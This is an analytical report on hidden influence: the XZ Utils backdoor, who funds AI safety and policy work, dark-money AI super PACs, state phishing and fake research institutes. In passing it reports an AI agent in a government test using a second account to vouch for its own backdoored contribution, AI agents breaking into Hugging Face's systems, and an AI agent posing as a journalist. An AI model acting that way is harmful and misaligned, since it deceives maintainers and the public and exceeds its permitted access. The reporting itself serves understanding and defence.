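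According to *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier, 2024), the sabotaged code was discovered weeks before it would have become part of Debian and Red Hat Linux. It had reached mostly pre-release versions, including the test version of Fedora 40. Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt it on 28 March, the same day Freund privately alerted the distributions. Nobody is known to have used the back door.

Another group of developers may have unknowingly helped expose the back door. They had been removing unnecessary components from the software that connected OpenSSH to XZ, and on 5 March they accepted a change that would have cut the connection in future versions. Freund assumes that the attacker anticipated this and rushed, and that with more time the attacker might have made the back door fast enough to escape his notice. He has no direct evidence for this, but the dates are consistent with it.

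### Who was behind it

Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. Reuters' *Why a near-miss cyberattack put US officials and the tech industry on edge* (2024) reported that the skill and patience involved led many who had examined the code to suspect an expert hacker or group, probably working for a powerful intelligence service. Skill and patience make a state plausible but don't rule out a well-funded criminal group, and no evidence has surfaced that points to a particular country.

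The time stamps on Tan's work show how weak the available clues are. Most carried the time zone of China and several neighbouring countries, which proves little because anyone can set a computer's clock to another time zone. A few were from a zone that includes Finland. Colomar (2024) checked these and called them a "red herring", since the changes were apparently Collin's own and had kept his time stamps when Tan added them. For a while they had looked like a slip that revealed where Tan really was.

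The sponsor in the XZ case has not been identified, but the hidden purpose and the effect on the software are certain. In most of the earlier cases, the sponsor is known and its effect is disputed.

### Other projects, similar emails

On 15 April 2024, two organizations that support open source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, warned that the attack might not be isolated. Their alert, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024), described similar emails sent under different names to the OpenJS Foundation, which looks after widely used JavaScript projects. The senders urged the foundation to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities" in one project and wanted to become maintainers, although they had done little for the project. The foundation gave none of them access. Its staff saw a similar pattern in two projects elsewhere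 and reported it to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

These approaches were much cruder than Tan's, and the alert did not show that the same people were behind them, or that whoever made them planned a back door. A developer of F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, described an older case in a Mastodon post quoted in 404 Media's *Bullying in Open Source Software Is a Massive Security Vulnerability*. The developer recalled that a newcomer had offered an improved search function while unknown accounts pressed the maintainers to accept it. The maintainers found that it would have opened a security hole. SecurityWeek, which dates the episode to 2020, noted that some people doubted the hole was deliberate.

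Such doubts are hard to settle because real users behave in much the same way. Freund says that maintainers routinely get messages meant to make them feel guilty, and advises treating pressure to give up control as the warning sign. Sock puppets have also become easier to run. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes a British government test in which an AI agent used a second account to vouch for its own malicious contribution, which the maintainer refused.

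### Money and review

The most common response was that someone should pay maintainers like Collin. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA said that the burden of security should not fall on a single maintainer, and that companies using open source software must contribute money or developers' time. Some money was already available from Alpha-Omega, which Microsoft, Google and Amazon finance to pay for security work on critical projects, and from the German government's Sovereign Tech Fund. But Mastronardi argues that large, visible projects attract most of the support, while small ones that much other software depends on still rely on a few volunteers.

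In May 2024, Collin published clean versions of XZ and notes from a review of the code (Collin, 2024). He opened an account for donations in January 2025. The project's website, Tukaani, still describes XZ as "mostly a single-person project", now with a supporting maintainer from another Linux distribution. Money would not have exposed Tan, who did good work for free, but it might have given Collin time to check that work or let him hire a colleague he chose himself.

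Arch Linux and the operating system Haiku immediately stopped using XZ's packaged releases and began building from the public source, which removes the place where Tan hid the script. In their alert, Ginn and Arasaratnam recommended that a second developer review every change, even a maintainer's, and that projects keep unreadable files to a minimum. This is sound advice, but XZ had only Collin and Tan to do the reviewing. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes moving review outside the project, with several reviewers certifying each component and a public log of who signed what, though somebody would have to pay the reviewers.

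### Identity checks and openness

Reviewers have less to catch if a false identity never gains authority. The April alert advised projects to know their maintainers, and to ask whether anyone had seen them at working group meetings or met them at events. Tan might well have failed that test. In *The xz Backdoor Should Not Happen Again*, the software developer Bozho proposed that security services and other organisations identify the riskiest projects and monitor how they recruit maintainers and how those maintainers behave. He thought this could have caught Tan. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) explores whether software could detect similar personas from their contribution records. But *Wolves in the Repository* found that Tan's record looked like a keen volunteer's, so a detector that caught every such persona would probably also flag many honest people.

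The objection to identity checks is that volunteer projects work because anybody can help. Many contributors use pseudonyms, some for privacy and some because their employer or government would disapprove, and they can leave if they have to show a passport. A project that loses them ends up with fewer maintainers, and XZ was vulnerable because it had only one. The White House's *Final OSSRFI Summary Report* (2024), which cited XZ, called for stronger security while preserving the features that make open source productive. NGI Commons' *Responding to XZ utils* similarly called for public funding and defended open collaboration.

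Identity checks may also stop the wrong people. An intelligence service can supply a passport, or recruit a real programmer with a real name. Julius Fleischmann of the Farfield Foundation was who he said he was, and meeting him helped to persuade Irving Kristol that the foundation's money was its own. Verifying Tan's identity would have shown who was writing the code but not necessarily on whose behalf. It would still have made the operation riskier, because a real person can lose a career or go to prison, whereas whoever ran Jia Tan could simply abandon the name.

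The alert's compromise was to keep contributions open to everyone and require more trust only for people who want control over the code. This doesn't affect most pseudonymous volunteers, but it excludes some good maintainers who won't reveal their identities. It also assumes that someone on the project has time to get to know the candidate. In XZ that would have been Collin, who had worked with Tan for months and thought he knew him.

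## Who pays for AI safety and AI policy work

Most AI safety donors publish their names, unlike whoever was behind Jia Tan, but critics object that there are so few of them. AI safety researchers look for ways to keep advanced AI systems under human control and prevent them from causing catastrophes. People in AI policy advise governments on what to do about these risks, and often move between the two kinds of work. Together, the two groups fit Haas's description of an epistemic community fairly well, as Kalish argued. They think advanced AI could do enormous harm, share ideas about how it might happen, have their own ways of judging evidence, and want governments and companies to act.

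### A small field outside the universities

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing about the dangers of self-improving machines, is about 25 years old. Until quite recently most academics thought the subject "very fringe", as the computer scientist David Krueger puts it in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, so the community built its own institutions. Career advisers steer students towards jobs, and training programmes such as MATS pair beginners with experienced mentors. Researchers post findings on the web forum LessWrong, often before or instead of sending them to a journal. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits people who have won "significant trust" from existing members.

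Many of these institutions grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort will do the most good. In 2025 the researcher Stephen McAleese made an organisation-by-organisation estimate that about 1,100 people worked in the field full time, up from about 400 in 2022. The field is probably larger now, since applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and funding has grown rapidly.

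The connections are personal as well as professional. METR, a non-profit that tests what the most advanced AI models can do, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's AI standards center. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient and other funders. The publication Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, found that people generally handled these ties in good faith.

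Critics inside the field worry more about how the closeness affects its ideas, and two of their complaints resemble industrial selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers" for the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers. Other researchers warned that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers on "scheming" AI, and that people who already fear such behaviour may see it too readily.

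### The figures and how people arrived at them

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gets most of the money it distributes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its own account of its recent commitments is *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects earlier estimates by the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and the philosopher Toby Ord.

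| Year | Sum | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $9 million | All AI safety spending | Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Effective altruists' spending on AI safety | 80,000 Hours, from Open Philanthropy's grants database |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Spending on reducing AI risk | Ord's range |
| 2024 | $168 million | One donor's technical safety, security and field-building grants | Coefficient Giving's own count of commitments |
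| 2025 | $351 million | The same | The same |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | The same | Its projection for the full year |

The early figures are rough and cover different things, so a growth rate calculated from the whole table would be unreliable. Coefficient's own figures are comparable with one another, and they show roughly a sixfold increase in two years. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Coefficient will pay some of these commitments over several years, so they overstate what the field spent in those periods. Transformer counted a little over $205 million from Coefficient for "navigating transformative AI" from January 2024 until soon after the change of name, while Coefficient's own total for 2024 and 2025 is $519 million. Coefficient may use broader categories, and a count of published grants would miss any it had not yet listed.

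No similar total exists for companies. AI companies do a growing share of safety research, but they rarely publish what it costs, and the same work often makes a product safer and easier to sell. Government funding is easier to find in individual announcements than as a total. Britain, for example, gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. American science agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, which is one reason the non-profits rely on private donors.

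Besides choosing among applications, Coefficient's staff encourage grantees to bring them bigger plans and consider it part of their job to help create organisations that ought to exist, according to the head of its AI safety grantmaking. They recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and recommended $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. A typical grant now needs the agreement of one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient made these changes to move faster, because it thinks transformative AI may be only a few years away. The changes also mean that at most a few dozen people decide much of what the field works on.

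In *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, Campos and Schiff describe several problems, including a lack of feedback loops. Unlike a company that loses sales when it backs the wrong product, a donor that backs the wrong theory of AI risk may not find out for years. The donors' initial convictions therefore matter a great deal.

All of this funding is open, so it isn't covert steering. Coefficient publishes its grants under its own name and explains why it makes them, so an official advised by one of its grantees can take that into account. Concentrated funding may still narrow a field's thinking, as Parmar argued about the American foundations.

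### What happened when FTX failed

The collapse of the Future Fund in 2022 showed how risky it was for the field to rely on a few donors. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, had set up the fund through the charitable arm of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. It paid for organisations, research and journalism across effective altruism and AI safety. In November FTX went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned, and the fund closed less than a year after it had opened. Some grantees never received money they had been counting on, and FTX's bankruptcy estate tried to recover money from others. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year.

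The recipients knew that Bankman-Fried was their sponsor, but not that his money came from deposits he had taken from his customers. Asking who the donor was would not have helped them, just as it did not help Irving Kristol at *Encounter*. However, there is no sign that Bankman-Fried concealed his reasons for giving, and his donations were among the most publicised things about him.

According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects about $40 billion a year in extra giving to all causes. The projection depended on both listings, and Anthropic has since gone public. Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation are likely to handle much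 of the money, so donors whose wealth comes from AI companies will probably fund a larger share of the work on the dangers of AI.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems it had commissioned from more than 60 mathematicians to test AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about a quarter of them, whereas earlier models had solved under 2 per cent. Around the same time, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. Many of the contributors had not known about that support, and some said later that they might not have taken part if they had.

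Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch should have been more open. He said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, but had verbally agreed not to train its models on them. Epoch kept back a separate set that OpenAI had not seen.

OpenAI's funding of the benchmark was certainly concealed, because its contract required secrecy. The mathematicians who contributed didn't know they were working on a product for a company that would be judged by it. There is no good evidence that the secrecy changed the benchmark's difficulty or the score. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and reported about 10 per cent, much lower than the score OpenAI had announced in December 2024. Epoch thought the difference might be due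 to a different version of the model, less computing power or a different selection of problems. An evaluator under OpenAI's influence would have had little reason to publish this result. But readers in December 2024 didn't know about the funding, so they couldn't ask whether it had given OpenAI an advantage.

OpenAI also decides which of its own research outsiders see. A former employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers therefore avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. Another former researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its risks. Two former employees' accounts do not establish a company-wide rule, but if they are right, the effect on readers would be the same as that of selective sharing.

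### Political groups and their unnamed donors

Since 2025 much larger sums have gone into politics. American super PACs may spend unlimited amounts on election advertising but must name their donors. Non-profits in the 501(c)(4) tax category may campaign on issues without naming their donors, and critics call their spending "dark money". A donor can influence an election anonymously by giving to one of these non-profits, which then passes the money to a super PAC.

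The clearest example of this comes from the side that wants stricter AI rules. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that the group had sent at least $5.5 million to three allied super PACs. Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million on condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections. The $5.5 million must therefore have come from other donors, whom Public First Action declined to name. Anthropic's condition is also weaker than it sounds, because a large gift for other purposes frees up other donors' money for elections.

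The AI policy researcher Michael Cohen, who appears in a super PAC's records because he gave to it directly, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Cohen wanted to counter the AI industry's own heavy political spending. The largest super PAC on the industry's side, Leading the Future, was better at naming its donors, who include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and OpenAI says it is not getting involved in the elections. The AI company Perplexity, which, as a government contractor, is barred from spending on elections, gave $100,000 through a separate legal entity.

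Unlike the other network, which obscured its donors, Leading the Future obscured where its money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's finding that the super PAC had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this breaks the disclosure rules.

Leading the Future's sister non-profit, Build American AI, almost certainly has undisclosed donors too. So does Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports the administration's approach to AI regulation and is led by the former Trump adviser Taylor Budowich. Transformer expected Innovation Council Action to set up a super PAC as well. At that point, Public First Action was the only one of the three groups passing dark money to super PACs, though the other two hid their donors just as thoroughly.

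### Influencers, invented reporters and anonymous accounts

In the spring of 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that a marketing agency, SM4, was offering social media influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video on behalf of Build American AI. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a statement by Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, includes long extracts from her report. The agency wanted influencers to present China's progress in AI as a threat to American families, and gave them lines to use. It began with lifestyle influencers popular with left-leaning women and then looked for political commentators. Two of the women who took part labelled their posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser.

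This influencer campaign was aimed at voters rather than experts, but later polls on American fears of Chinese AI may reflect some of its effects. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* describes a related plan to recruit "advocates" for Build American AI. The plan apparently follows the example of Stand With Crypto, a cryptocurrency group that gave politicians letter grades and sent supporters to lobby at the Capitol. Few of those supporters became effective organisers, but they made the industry look popular.

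Another operation approached people in the safety community directly. In February 2026 a journalist at a news site called The Wire by Acutus emailed the campaign group PauseAI, asking for comment for an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* reports that an investigation in Model Republic concluded that the journalist was an AI agent and that AI had generated nearly the whole site.

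It is less clear who was responsible. PauseAI says the site's ownership appears to trace back to OpenAI, while the Tech Oversight Project says Leading the Future was behind it. The newsletter Obsolete reports that Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used such AI "journalists". Leading the Future replied that it had not known about the platform and did not use it, and that a vendor apparently had used it. This may be true, since a sponsor whose vendors hire other vendors can benefit from a deception without knowing about it. Nothing public so far shows whether anyone at Leading the Future asked for the fake reporters.

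Lorenz and the Midas Project also investigated anonymous social media accounts that insulted critics of the AI industry. Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* claims in its headline that Leading the Future paid for accounts that posed as its opponents and called for violence. The text says only that the accounts were "tied to people connected to" the super PAC, and that almost everyone who spread the posts was an affiliate of Leading the Future, including its leader and a senior OpenAI executive. Sharing a post does not prove that somebody paid for it. If the headline is right, though, this tactic was more damaging than insults, because officials might have dismissed genuine safety advocates as extremists because of statements their opponents had written.

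### Election spending

The election spending itself was mostly open. Using federal records, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) calculated that Leading the Future and its rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million on the 2026 congressional primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had written an AI regulation bill in the state legislature. He lost in June, and later told The Intercept that the spending had helped draw attention to the issue.

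By the general election, the industry had changed its approach. Only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, and Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Sledge argues, with support from campaign finance experts, that AI had become so unpopular that the industry's backing could hurt a candidate. Curi (2026) reported on 14 October, in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that donors on the safety side were moving in the opposite direction.

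This spending targets voters and politicians, and anyone can look up most of the donors. It still affects experts, because someone who drafts an AI bill now knows that a named opponent may spend millions against it. Bores's defeat does not show that the money decided the race, since both networks spent on it and candidates also lose for other reasons.

### Evaluators and their donors' shares

AI companies and some politicians want outside evaluators to check new models, so it matters who pays the evaluators. The critic Kevin Bass (2026) argued on X that METR cannot judge Anthropic independently. He says Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, where they grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and came to make up most of its portfolio. Good Ventures pays for much of the safety field. If Anthropic failed, METR's funders would have far less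 to give, so METR has a reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

Some of this is plausible, and people inside the field have similar concerns. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and another major donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, are "pretty leveraged into AI". Chen asked colleagues how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose most of their value within two years. One said that Anthropic's Claude model had put the chance at 10 per cent, but that their own guess would have been higher.

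But Bass goes too far in saying that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". A donor's shareholding is an indirect interest, and it does not give Anthropic control over METR's grants. Bass also claims both that METR's backers profit when people fear AI and that they have a financial reason not to harm Anthropic. These claims suggest opposite biases, but they could both be true if METR exaggerated the risks of AI while going easy on Anthropic's models. Researchers can test this by comparing METR's findings on Anthropic's models with its findings on competitors' models, ideally with a second evaluator who has no such donors repeating some of the tests.

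Redwood Research might have the opposite conflict of interest. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI brought in outside investigators, including Redwood's chief scientist. Redwood relies on funding from Coefficient, whose main donors have a stake in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of leading AI models is becoming "a derivative" of the companies' valuations. That fits how the money would move if share prices fell, but it is less clear that valuations affect what investigators find. Redwood's investigation would be a poor example of such an effect, since its donors' stake in a competitor gives it little financial reason to be lenient with OpenAI.

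*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that opposes online censorship, makes the broader criticism that the same network of donors pays for research on alarming incidents and for journalists who report them, then proposes its own members as official referees. The donors do support journalism, and this is openly reported. In October 2026, Tani's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* described a non-profit close to the safety movement that was paying for coverage of AI. Readers can allow for this funding only if it is disclosed in each article, and not just in a press release.

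### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whose three-year terms began in February 2026, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. It writes a yearly assessment of AI's risks and benefits for governments. Governments disagreed from the start about who could be trusted to sit on it. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* records that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated. State operations are a separate problem, but open nominations at least let other states object publicly.

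The UN's AI panel started without settled rules on conflicts of interest. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, a plenary of member states decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found that the panel's first report listed its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder built on technology wealth. It left out how much each gave, any conditions attached and the members' own interests. The report focused most on advanced AI and catastrophic risks, which some of the panel's best-known members also research. Tucker and colleagues do not doubt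 the members' integrity and say that the missing information is not evidence of capture. They want itemised declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest and pooled funding, so that nobody can link a finding to one government's money. They disclose that Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it had assessed, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts". Such ties are common in a field with so few funders, and excluding everyone who has them might leave out many of the people who know most about advanced AI. The panel could easily have disclosed its ties itself, but the public learned about them from a newspaper investigation.

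### Has industry captured AI policy?

Policy researchers have studied the companies' influence under the name "regulatory capture." Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), define it as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. Influence alone doesn't count as capture, and they stress that companies have to take part in making policy, because they know things about their systems that officials don't.

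Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They asked about a list of possible channels of influence and noted how many interviews mentioned each one:

| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Setting the policy agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy to officials | 13 |
| Influence on academics and think tanks | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
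| The industry's status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. Most were more concerned about weak rules, or none at all, than about heavy regulation that keeps smaller rivals out of the market, which is what safety advocates and the large AI companies are usually accused of wanting. The interviewees gave examples from Europe, where companies had tried to widen an exemption for open source models.

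The table shows which channels informed people notice, not which ones work. Wei and colleagues chose interviewees partly through their own contacts and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the industry's view is missing. The interviews also took place before the first big AI super PAC launched in August 2025. An expert who thought at the time that industry had not captured AI policy might answer differently today.

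### Is the safety movement manufactured?

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, has argued that public distrust of AI is manufactured. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced much of the money behind hundreds of groups calling for strict AI regulation to a small circle of donors. The donors include Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the total comes to more than $1 billion.

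The strongest version of this argument holds even if everyone involved is sincere. A legislator may hear from a think tank, a testing organisation, a university centre and a reporter, and take their agreement as independent confirmation, when the same few people have helped to fund all of them. The CIA's network also relied on sincere people whom a sponsor had chosen. An important difference is that the AI safety donors declared most of their grants, which is partly why Weiss-Blatt could reconstruct their network, but few legislators will do the same research before a hearing.

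The field's defenders reply that donors paid for what researchers already believed. History partly supports this. Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom were writing about the danger in the early 2000s, when hardly anybody would pay for such work, so their ideas can't have come from later grants. Even in 2017, the whole field spent only about $9 million. But the claim about selection could still be true, since donors may have given less to researchers who worried about discrimination or surveillance.

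Sacks's claim about the public is weaker than his claim about organisations. Sledge attributes the backlash mainly to data centres and fear for jobs. These issues affect people directly and were never the main focus of donors interested in human extinction. The safety groups may have made the public more anxious, but people opposing a data centre in Wisconsin already have a reason to object in their own electricity bills.

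The industry can make a good case for itself too. Its companies have the models, the data and the engineers, and most of the money behind Leading the Future comes from named donors. Some of their executives have warned loudly about the dangers. Transformer calls this "safety-washing", because the warnings also justify building the technology quickly before someone worse does. It is hard to tell sincere concern from marketing when both would lead a company to publish the same statement.

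### How to tell whether money changed conclusions

Evidence could settle some of these disputes, and AI safety has better records than most of the fields in earlier cases. Many researchers have argued on public web forums for years under their own names, so someone could compare what they wrote about the likelihood of catastrophe, or about a particular company, before and after their first large grant. If their views mostly stayed the same, defenders would be right that the grants went to people who already held those views. A shift towards the donor's position would support Sacks, particularly if similar researchers without grants did not change their views.

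An even better test would compare applicants who only just received a grant with those who only just missed one, because the two groups should be alike in most other ways. Coefficient has the records to do this and could give them to outside researchers. The collapse of the Future Fund offers a similar test, since it took money away from some grantees for reasons that had nothing to do with their research. If those grantees then dropped topics the donor had liked and took up others, the grants had been influencing their choice of questions. The study would also have to count people who left the field altogether.

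Neither method would detect a donor that changed the field by bringing in new people. To detect that, researchers would need to track what new papers are about and who writes them each year, and check whether money for a subject such as mechanistic interpretability came before or after the rise in interest. Barnes and Bero's comparison of reviews of passive smoking could also be repeated for papers on AI risk. Reviewers who did not know who had funded each paper would record its conclusion, and somebody else would then match the conclusions with the authors' funders. The results would be as hard to interpret as they were for tobacco, but if funded and unfunded authors differed greatly, officials would at least know how much a paper's funding matters.

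## State operations aimed at AI policy experts

Researchers can compare experts' conclusions with their funding only if someone has recorded that funding. A foreign state can approach AI policy experts without paying them. In the autumn of 2026, the security company Proofpoint described a group linked to China that had tried to do this by email.

### Hackers posing as colleagues

The group, which Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) calls TA419, began a campaign on 8 July by impersonating Lynne Parker, formerly the second-ranking official in the White House science office. Later it also impersonated the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. Some emails invited AI policy researchers to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee", and others asked for help with a Senate committee's report on export controls. In February the group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked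 a think tank analyst for views on the American military's use of Claude, which *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) describes as a very controversial subject at the time.

The first email contained nothing dangerous, but anyone who replied received a link to a fake Microsoft sign-in page. According to *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026), the page passed whatever the victim typed to Microsoft in real time, so the password and the one-time security code both worked. The hackers kept a copy of the open session, which let them into the account.

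The hackers approached fewer than 10 people at a handful of organisations, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters report. Their targets worked on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. The security firm Proofpoint thinks the hackers wanted to learn how American policy was developing, not only to steal technology. It did not say whether they got into any account, and it did not tie them directly to the Chinese government, which denies cyberespionage. Proofpoint linked the group to China by its malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets. The choice of targets is weaker evidence than the other two because it relies on an assumption about whom China would want to spy on.

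This was spying, and nobody has reported an attempt to change what the targets thought. But the information gained could help someone steer them later. Anyone reading a think tank's email would learn which researchers were undecided, who was short of money and what the next report would recommend, all of which a sponsor needs to know before choosing whom to support. They could also leak selected genuine messages, or write to colleagues from a researcher's real account.

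One target was Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. He told Reuters that the invitation "felt slightly, nebulously off", and after checking with others in the field he realised that the sender was an impostor. In a small community, that check takes a few messages. Proofpoint recommends that experts verify unexpected approaches through another channel and use sign-in methods, such as passkeys, that a fake page can't copy. But the group also relied on the field's small size, since an invitation from Parker is only tempting to people who know who she is.

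### False research institutes

The advisory committee existed only in an email, but Russian operators have built research bodies with websites and, in one case, staff. OpenAI exposed two of these bodies in 2026 after finding that the people behind them used ChatGPT. Nobody has reported that either targeted AI policy, but the method would work for any subject on which officials listen to institutes.

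The first called itself the International Burke Institute and gave an address in Israel. Its website, registered in February 2025, listed famous experts, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from other publications. Some carried the wrong author's name. An article by three researchers at the Migration Policy Institute, for example, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The institute also published an index of national "sovereignty" that portrayed Russia favourably, and reports attacking Western governments. One report referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", probably a machine-translation error, since *svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the coalition's nickname.

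Jessica Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the list included at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, where she works, and that none of them had heard of the institute. According to Meta, the operators also tried to place fake papers by invented authors on genuine research-hosting sites. In an unsigned statement, the institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings. OpenAI could not tell how the operators in Russia were connected with a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions.

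The second body, the Social Research Center, presented itself as a research platform on Latin America's Indian diaspora and the region's relations with India. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operators appeared to control the center through an invented identity. They hired people in Latin America to interview experts and write reports, and OpenAI thinks these people worked in good faith without knowing who employed them. Most of what the center published seems to have been their original research. The center resembles the CIA's fronts much more closely than the Burke Institute does. The Congress for Cultural Freedom also relied on people doing sincere work for a sponsor they did not know, whereas the Burke Institute simply took scholars' names.

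The two also differ in how easy they were to catch. A scholar who finds her name on a strange website can object, and a search engine will turn up the originals of copied articles. Neither check would have exposed the Latin American center, whose employees and research were both genuine. It was exposed because the operators used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. These reports are useful evidence, but like any sponsor's papers, they can exaggerate. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the operators sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

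Both institutes seem to have had little influence. OpenAI put the Burke Institute at the lower end of the third level on a six-level scale of reach. Most of the institute's social media posts had few views, though related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Of the operations OpenAI described in October 2026, the ones that placed stories in established media, where an editor's acceptance adds credibility, reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts. Iranian operators, for example, placed nearly 100 articles under seven invented names, including at least 21 in the Middle East Monitor, a London publication.

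### Chinese accounts and American data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT users, probably in China, whose accounts the company had banned. Their campaigns were about AI and relied on fake accounts, but they addressed the public rather than experts.

The first group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients included provincial governments. Its members posed as Americans and produced short comments and comic strips arguing that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. They posted these on X with links to real news stories about the power market. Their hashtags, which included #datacentersuccess, suggest they were not very familiar with the debate. The second group attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and one of its members called the accounts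 a "water army", the Chinese term for people who flood a site with coordinated comments. OpenAI also linked this group to a network of X accounts that falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had been stolen.

Most of the posts got little or no response. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of its scale, meaning that it stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond the operators' own accounts.

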